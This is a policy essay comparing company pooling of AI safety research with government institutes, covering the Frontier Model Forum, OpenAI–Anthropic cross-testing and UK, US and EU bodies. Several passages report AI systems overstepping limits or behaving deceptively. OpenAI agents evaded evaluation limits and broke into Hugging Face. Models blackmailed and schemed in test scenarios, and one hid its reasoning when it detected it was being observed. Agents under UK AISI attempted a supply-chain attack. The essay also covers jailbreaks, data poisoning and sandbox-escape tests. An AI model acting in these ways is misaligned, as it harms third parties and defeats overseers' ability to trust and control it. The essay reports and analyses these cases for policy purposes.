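# Pooling AI safety research among companies or keeping it in government institutes

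## The choice between company pooling and government institutes

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the harm that an AI model could do. It covers tests, safeguards and methods for making models behave as their makers intend. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies know more than anyone about the risks of their own systems. But they compete for customers, investors and staff, so each has reasons to keep its findings private and to present its models as safe.

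AI companies and governments have been trying two remedies since 2023. The companies can pool their safety research through a body of their own, or governments can set up public institutes that do the research and check the companies.

### Three examples of safety research

Testing for a dangerous ability means giving a model a task that only a capable wrongdoer could complete and seeing how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, did this with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and published the result at the start of December 2026. The institute had planned to use the test, a set of cyberattack problems, for several months. According to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber, the model completed it in 5 hours and 18 minutes with about $50 of usage,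 using attack tactics that the institute had never seen in its tests. The institute tested a copy without the barriers against cyberattack found on OpenAI's public models, so the result measures what the model can do, which may be a good deal more than an ordinary customer could get out of it.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and run filters to catch what slips through. Other people look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer anyway. To harden the safeguards, researchers search for jailbreaks themselves, retrain the model or the filter on the ones that work, and then attack again. They pause when new jailbreaks take too long or cost too much to find, and resume when somebody finds one. OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections against high-risk cyber requests, and that anyone wanting wider access must pass a further security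 review.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training rather than written by people. Researchers record the activity inside the model while it works and look for patterns that match something recognisable, such as a topic, a falsehood, or a sign that the model has detected a test. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

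Developers have mostly relied on an easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found this reasoning harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, than in its predecessor, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The model began to detect when it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly. It was still poor at hiding its reasoning on complex tasks, so the written reasoning retains some value, but the case for examining the model's internal computation is now stronger.

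### Why a few companies hold the means

All of this work needs a model, but the degree of access it needs varies. Anyone can send questions to a released product, but only the developer of a closed model can supply it before release or with the safeguards off, open up its weights and training records, or retrain it to close a gap. Almost anyone could afford the fifty dollars of usage in the British cyber test, but the test used an unreleased model without its safeguards, which was not for sale.

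Other parts of the work are expensive. Testers need skilled people to design a hard test and computing power to run it many times on many models. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful systems before release. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that the funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Hassabis is not neutral, since his company is one of those that would pay, and funders tend to gain influence. Still, the US government's own institute receives only about $10 million a year.

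Recruiting staff may be the smallest obstacle for government institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with attracting top technical people to government at less than private-sector salaries.

There is also a large exception to the companies' control over the means of doing safety research. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can study how such a model works internally, strip its safeguards or try out new ones. The AI Security Institute compared leading open-weight models with closed ones on cyberattack tasks and found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Outsiders can therefore do a good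 deal of safety research on fairly recent systems without asking anyone's permission. But they can't do this with closed models from the latest few months, where new dangerous abilities tend to appear first.

### The actors

- Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.
- The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, and through which six large developers now share safety information.
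- UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that researches and tests advanced AI. Until 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute.
- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart, inside the Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in late 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of the writing about it uses the name CAISI.
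- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and so has legal powers over developers that the British and American institutes lack.
- METR is a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Private evaluators like it examine unreleased models by agreement with the developers.

### Two arrangements and their mixtures

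In the pure form of pooling, competing developers exchange safety information or do safety research jointly, and they alone pay for the work, staff it and decide what to publish. The nearest existing example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models (*FMF Information Sharing*). Pooling is attractive because the people who find a problem can tell the people best placed to fix it, and because nobody has to negotiate for access to the models, which the participants own.

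In a purely public arrangement, a government institute hires its own researchers, develops its own tests, examines the companies' models and reports what it finds. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, compared this with the work of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. A car regulator can buy a car from a dealer and wreck it, but UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, relies on the goodwill of the developers it tests.

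The two arrangements can be combined, and most people now proposing an industry body say they want some combination. Hassabis suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that industry standards would "complement — not replace — mandatory federal safeguards and democratic oversight", according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. In November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call" under which the companies will permit some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the American and Chinese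 governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was still unclear how the pledges would be enforced.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants neither company pooling nor government institutes. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and believes each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

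Research, testing and oversight are separate jobs, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one. Research produces knowledge and methods, such as a new way to detect deception in a model or a better filter. Testing applies a method to a particular model and reports the result. Oversight decides what must be done about the result, and it needs the power to enforce that decision. The American car regulator does all three. UK AISI does research and testing, but it cannot order a company to delay a release.

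Research, testing and oversight are separate jobs, and an argument about who should do one does not settle who should do the others. The companies' expertise is a strong reason to have them do research, and to do it jointly. It is a much weaker reason to let them run the official tests of their models, and no reason to let them decide whether they have passed. An institute's independence is worth most in testing and oversight. It matters less in research, provided that others can repeat the work. Someone could consistently want companies to pool their research, a public institute to test the models, and a regulator with legal powers to act on the results.

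### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got around the limits of an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to coordinate in slowing the development of its most advanced systems. Three days later Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not jointly halting development, according to Asianet Newsable.

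By late September the three companies had a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to 李's account on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. So the American companies turned to a purely private body at least partly because there was no public one to join. Federal safeguards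 in the United States remain largely voluntary, and the binding rules come from states such as California and New York (Tam, *United States*).

Britain, by contrast, has leaned toward government institutes. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI believes, though without certainty, that AI abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that he means to make human control of AI the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20.

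### Four questions on which the choice turns

Companies may not share enough when left to themselves. A company loses little by warning others about a jailbreak that works on everybody's models. But a technique that makes its own model noticeably safer may be a selling point, and a report of its own agents' misconduct may be embarrassing. If companies share only what they lose little by sharing, pooling will appear more extensive than it is.

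Sharing safety research may harm competition. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere later signed the Paris call, so he seems to object more to who writes the rules than to having them. Lehane sees no need for an antitrust waiver, while two US senators have proposed a narrow one for sharing information about certain grave threats. The question is harder when companies discuss the timing of releases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether competition law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

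It is hard to decide what a company must disclose, and to whom, because outsiders cannot judge a safeguard without learning something about how it works, and those details can help rivals and attackers. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. This would let a few people see sensitive material under agreed terms without publishing it, but the public would have to trust them.

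The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting the outputs of AI on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to a company's statements about its own models, and to a government institute's reports if the institute cannot show what it examined. A body needs access to check a company's statements and the power to impose consequences to hold the company to account, and it may have one without the other. Under the White House's voluntary accord with six technology companies, each signatory is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor may well see more than a government institute does, but it will have been hired by the company it audits.

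## What companies share when they pool safety research

Pooling can range from a private warning about a jailbreak to an agreement among rivals to withhold a dangerous model. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists half a dozen forms, including joint testing, shared computing power and agreed pauses in development. These fall into four kinds, which differ in how much a company reveals and how much it decides jointly with others.

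- Exchanging reports of threats and flaws: a company tells its rivals about a jailbreak, an attacker or a dangerous ability that it has found. It chooses what to send, and each recipient chooses what to do about it.
- Building shared tools or funding joint research: companies put money, computing power or staff into work that all of them can use. They must agree on a budget and on what deserves study.
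- Testing one another's models: a company lets a rival's researchers hunt for faults in its models, perhaps with some safeguards switched off, and accepts that the rival may publish the results.
- Agreeing on common standards or release conditions: companies decide together how to measure a risk, or what a model must pass before its maker releases it. Each gives up some control over its own products.

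Each step down this list requires a company to give up more secrecy, more independence, or both. A company that pays into a research fund reveals less than one that shares a jailbreak, but it has to agree with its competitors on how to spend the money. Legal risk also tends to rise, because competition law is stricter about joint decisions on products than about shared warnings.

### The agreement of March 2025

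When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its founders gave it the task of setting up secure channels for sharing information about AI risks. A signed agreement took another 20 months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year working out what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the forum practised with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the forum alerted researchers doing similar work at the other companies.

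All six members signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum calls the agreement voluntary and describes it as enabling companies to share, which suggests that no member has to report any particular finding. Whatever a member does share must fall into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
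- Threats are attempts to get into a frontier model or tamper with it without permission. A member might pass on who the attackers are, how they work and what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

A company that receives such information may use it only in certain ways. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses. The company may use the information to improve its threat detection, safeguards, misuse monitoring and incident response plans. It may also use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems, design tests, do safety research, write internal safety policies and develop its models more safely, for instance by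 generating artificial training examples that close a known gap.

This list matters most for capabilities of concern. If a company learns that a rival's model can plan a cyberattack by itself, it gets a warning and also a hint about the rival's progress. The agreement forbids the company to use that hint commercially, but its researchers can't unlearn what they have read, and the forum describes no procedure for checking how recipients use the information.

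The forum has said less about the legal and technical arrangements. It runs a confidential exchange under terms meant to protect intellectual property and keep members within competition law. It also says it brings together the teams who build technical fixes, so a warning should reach people who can act on it.

All three categories cover problems, so a better way of training a model to behave has no category, even though most people would count it as safety research. Members seem to have shared some remedies too, but the agreement is mainly a system for warnings.

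### What the members say they have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the exchange to prepare material on dual-use prompts, which could equally come from a researcher or an attacker. This material includes guidance on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for testing whether they do. In its May brief, the forum called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across the member companies.

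Neither document gives any counts, including how many reports the members exchanged or how many came from each company. The documents also don't include how quickly anyone acted on the reports or which safeguards improved, and they cite no one outside the forum who has checked the claims.

The forum has a good reason to keep the contents secret, since publishing a collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to totals. If the forum reported that six companies had exchanged, say, forty jailbreaks and closed thirty of them within a month, the public would learn how busy the channel was and attackers would gain nothing. Totals for each member would also show whether one or two companies supplied most of the warnings. It is reasonable to believe that the channel works and that something useful passes through it, but without these totals there is no basis for estimating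 how much.

The Frontier Model Forum is also small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. That is less than a third of what the American government's institute receives. The forum's board consists of one employee from each member company, most of them in policy posts, so it has no outside director to press for fuller figures.

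### Sharing, reporting and response

People often speak of information sharing as though it would also tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that are easy to run together:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | Immediately after someone identifies an incident |
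| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing it |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

Incident response, incident reporting and information sharing are separate activities, and a company could do any one of them without the other two. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how they differ. Shutting down the OpenAI agents and securing the systems they had entered was incident response. Formally notifying a government authority about the break-in would be incident reporting. Information sharing would be OpenAI explaining to other developers how its agents got around the limits of the evaluation, so that those developers could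 inspect their own test systems.

Companies usually report because a law or an order requires it, but sharing depends on trust. The forum argues that companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. It would therefore leave near-misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels, require formal reports only for clearly defined serious events, and ensure that taking part in the exchange does not itself trigger a duty to report.

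This makes sense, because an authority that receives a notice of every anomaly will struggle to find the serious ones. But the forum's table lists researchers and governments among those who share information, and as of May 2026 its own channel reached only the six member companies. The forum was still exploring information-sharing with governments. Meserole, who runs the forum, told a congressional subcommittee that many developers have separate voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He urged lawmakers to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones. A government that follows his advice will depend on companies choosing to report early warning signs.

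### Money and tools in common

The AI Safety Fund is the Frontier Model Forum's main joint research venture, and outsiders do the research. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, its four founding members set up the fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The forum gives the fund's size as $12 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum then took over the fund's management.

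The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants. In the first, 12 recipients received $4 million for work on biological safety tests, methods for assessing dangerous abilities and ways of spotting deceptive behaviour in models. In the second, in November 2025, 11 recipients received just over $5.2 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that reviewers chose them from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, is building monitors that look for scheming in an agent's behaviour without access to the model's internals. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins designed to imitate dangerous ones. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

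SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used one early grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 expert-validated questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about solving practical problems in virus research. A model that answers them well could help a legitimate laboratory, but it could also help someone trying to make a pathogen. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test, so the companies have paid for a tool that a government institute can use on their models.

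The companies reveal almost nothing about their own systems when they fund research jointly, which makes this form of pooling easy to agree on but limits what grantees can do. Grants average between $300,000 and $500,000, but money alone doesn't give researchers access to a closed model's weights or training records. Much of the funded work is therefore on tests and monitors that can run from outside. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, and the forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles.

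### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. They exchanged results to catch misunderstandings before both published reports on 27 August. The tests mostly concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend when a situation encourages or pressures it to do otherwise.

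Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's standard developer API. Each also relaxed some of its own models' external filters, which would have blocked the test questions. The results therefore describe how the models themselves behaved, and customers using ChatGPT or the Claude app might have encountered additional safeguards.

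Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented a scenario, played the user and held a long conversation with the tested model. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversation. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst, often giving detailed help with making drugs or bombs or with planning terrorist attacks when their standing instructions encouraged it. In most cases a simple request was enough. The reasoning model o3, which works through a problem before answering, matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests. It was also the most cautious, wrongly refusing in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

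In separate scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the other models.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time when tested on factual questions without web search, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret, but they were easier to fool with harmful questions rephrased as history, such as how people used to do something forbidden. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios designed to provoke scheming, 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and the two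 companies' models hardly differed overall.

Neither company's report names a serious fault in its own models that it hadn't already known about, though one would expect a rival to find problems that a company's own testers had missed. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had learned about limitations in their models but didn't name any. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. It valued being tested on subjects outside its usual range, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders.

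The more specific findings were about the tests themselves. OpenAI used an automated grader to score resistance to jailbreaks, and it sometimes marked models down for redirecting a harmful request to something harmless instead of refusing outright. This affected the Claude models' scores more than those of OpenAI's models. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on that test. Anthropic's researchers had built their test software around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of the conversations, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar to them.

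A company that tests only its own models would struggle to notice such flaws, because it developed the tests and the models together. This seems to me the best argument for cross-testing from the exercise.

A test built around one company's models can be unfair to another company's, which is another reason not to treat a rival's results as an official verdict.

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested only models that the other had already released, so the findings could not affect those releases. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. Anthropic's researchers had to leave out any test that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Felstead suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting the attention of competition regulators. They gave each other less access than OpenAI later gave UK AISI, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its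 release and without its safeguards against cyberattack.

The companies called the exercise a pilot. OpenAI wrote that standardised test software could make future rounds easier, and thought UK AISI and CAISI could help with it. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic were less enthusiastic. They expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of the company's safety work, because such tests take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They preferred to publish test materials for anyone to use. In March 2026 Felstead still cited the 2025 exercise as his example of what rival developers can do together.

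### From common measures to release conditions

Most of what the Frontier Model Forum publishes is shared guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026, on subjects from biological safety tests to the unauthorised copying of models. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another sorts the results of biological tests into those suitable for the public, those suitable only for trusted experts and those a company should keep to itself.

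In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum introduced a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on four points: how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily someone could discover it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

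A common scale should make shared warnings more useful, because a company that receives twenty jailbreaks needs to know which to fix first. The scale works only if different people give the same jailbreak roughly the same score, which the forum still has to test. The forum called this first version preliminary and invited public comments until 21 December 2026.

The scale leaves each company free to decide how to respond to a severe jailbreak, whereas a release condition would take away some of that freedom. Felstead describes the most demanding version, a coordinated pause, in which a developer whose model failed an agreed safety threshold would tell its competitors, and all of them would stop developing models of that type until they had adequate protections. Each participant would have to reveal failures it could otherwise keep quiet and let a joint rule override its own plans. A court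 could also see such a pact as an agreement to restrict output. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may have to decide how much to limit companies' freedom in this way.

### Developers outside the forum

The March 2025 agreement covers only members of the Frontier Model Forum, which leaves out SpaceXAI, Cohere and the Chinese developers. In February 2026 the forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Its conditions for full membership may be part of the difficulty. The forum says a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. These conditions are sensible for a group that handles dangerous information, but they also mean that a developer with poor safeguards, which has the most to gain from the warnings, is among the least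 likely to receive them.

Attackers can choose the weakest model available, so differences between models' safeguards matter to everyone. FAR.AI, a research organisation that received an AI Safety Fund grant, measured these differences in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

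Grok's result is consistent with the idea that outsiders miss what the members know, but Gemini's is not, because Google helped found the forum and had signed the sharing agreement 16 months earlier. Gemini's age may partly explain its result, since Meserole counts Gemini 3.1 among the leading models at the start of 2026, alongside versions of Claude and GPT older than the ones that held up. But FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, based entirely on defences that other developers were already using. Better protection was therefore available in the industry, but Google had not given Gemini enough of it.

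## What government institutes do and what they depend on

FAR.AI could expose Gemini's weak safeguards because Google was already selling access to the model. Government institutes try to find such faults before a model goes on sale. UK AISI also does a good deal of research that isn't about any particular company's model.

### Research at UK AISI

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years' funding at the current rate, but if the money is spread over several years, the annual budget will rise by less than £120 million.

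The institute is best known for testing advanced AI models. Its director, Beaumont (2025), reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had examined more than 30 by the end of 2025. Its researchers also study AI systems in general. For a paper in *Science*, they ran experiments with more than 76,000 people to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. They also studied data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and concluded that it may be easier than experts had believed, because a tiny amount of corrupted training data can affect the finished model.

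In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of open-weight protein models, which biologists use but which could also help someone make a weapon. Developers can try to make these models safe by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The researchers found that this filtering removed the harmful abilities and largely spared the useful ones, but that its effect might not last if someone trained the model further. Companies that sell closed chatbots have little commercial reason to pay for a study like this.

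The AI Security Institute gives away much of its software. Inspect, released in 2024, is a framework for building and running tests on language models. Testers supply the tasks, and Inspect handles the prompts, the model's use of tools, longer conversations and grading, which a second model can do. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics all use the institute's tools. Two later tools are narrower. ControlArena helps researchers test ways of containing a model they don't trust, and SandboxEscapeBench measures whether AI agents can break out of the sealed environments used to test them. In June 2026 the institute also released parts of its own testing infrastructure, with a playbook for organisations interested in "building their own AISI".

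Its largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on alignment. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. That is more than three times what the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has given out, though it comes from a coalition and not from the British government alone. Single grants can reach £1 million, at least twice the AI Safety Fund's average grant. But the programme has closed to applicants, and AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar round in 2026 is unlikely.

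Government research carries risks too. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under the institute's supervision took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar accidents, and a public institute that runs the same dangerous experiments needs the same precautions.

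### CAISI's smaller programme

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions CAISI's work with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems without exposing confidential data, and an effort to develop standards for AI agents.

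The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The funding comparisons differ mostly because CAISI is spreading a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years, and Transformer counts half of it, for a total of about $15 million this year.

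Transformer also notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The reports may understate CAISI's contribution, since CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, but the gap fits with the difference in money and staff between the two institutes.

### Agreements in London and Washington, powers in Brussels

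UK AISI and CAISI can get unreleased models only by agreement with the developers. UK AISI's agreements include a research partnership with Google DeepMind to share data and publish together, and commitments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to work with the institute. In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) that cover tests before and after release. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with some or all safeguards removed.

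The EU AI Office has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must give them access. It can require the company to reduce a serious risk or, if necessary, to withdraw the model from the European market. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

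These powers are for enforcement, so the office may evaluate a model to check whether a provider has obeyed the law or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. UK AISI has a broader purpose, and its researchers can spend months on a question simply because the answer would be useful. It has therefore published more research than the European office, but it lacks the office's legal authority. So far no government has combined that kind of research record and legal authority in one body.

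### The American executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the US government a larger part in examining new models. Anthropic's Mythos had shown that a model could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people can, and the order deals mainly with that danger. It set up a voluntary process, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes in detail:

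1. A developer offers the government a model for evaluation.
2. Security agencies measure the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using a classified set of benchmarks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
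4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Trump also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse overlaps with the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, but it would bring in organisations that have to repair the vulnerable software, such as power companies and banks.

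An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut because developers could now comply without delaying a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The review gives the government time to prepare for what a model can do, but if it finds something alarming on day 29, the order gives it no power to stop the release. The order also expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned clients that companies could come to feel obliged to accept this kind of voluntary review.

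The choice of the NSA matters for public research because an intelligence agency, though it may be good at judging cyberattacks, can't easily publish its methods for academics and rival developers to check. A month earlier, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Under the order, CAISI's parent is one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and that the White House then declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

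### Reasons to do the research in government

A government institute has no model to sell, so it can publish a study that makes every developer look bad, or find that an expensive safeguard is useless, without losing customers. It can also run the same tests on every company's models, which avoids part of the problem that OpenAI and Anthropic ran into when each used tests built around its own models. But governments have their own interests. A government that wants its national companies to win a race with China may not welcome a report that one of them has been careless. That pressure comes from ministers and officials and varies by country, whereas every company in an industry body has a product to protect.

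Governments also know things about threats that companies don't. Intelligence services know how hostile states conduct cyberattacks, and defence laboratories know at which steps most attempts to make a weapon fail. A tester with that knowledge can test whether a model helps with those steps, rather than whether it can recite textbook facts. The AI Security Institute made this argument for state evaluators in 2024. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and with defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. CAISI brings in specialists from across the US government through a task force on national security risks. A private body could hire people with security clearances, but it would still depend on the government to share this knowledge with them.

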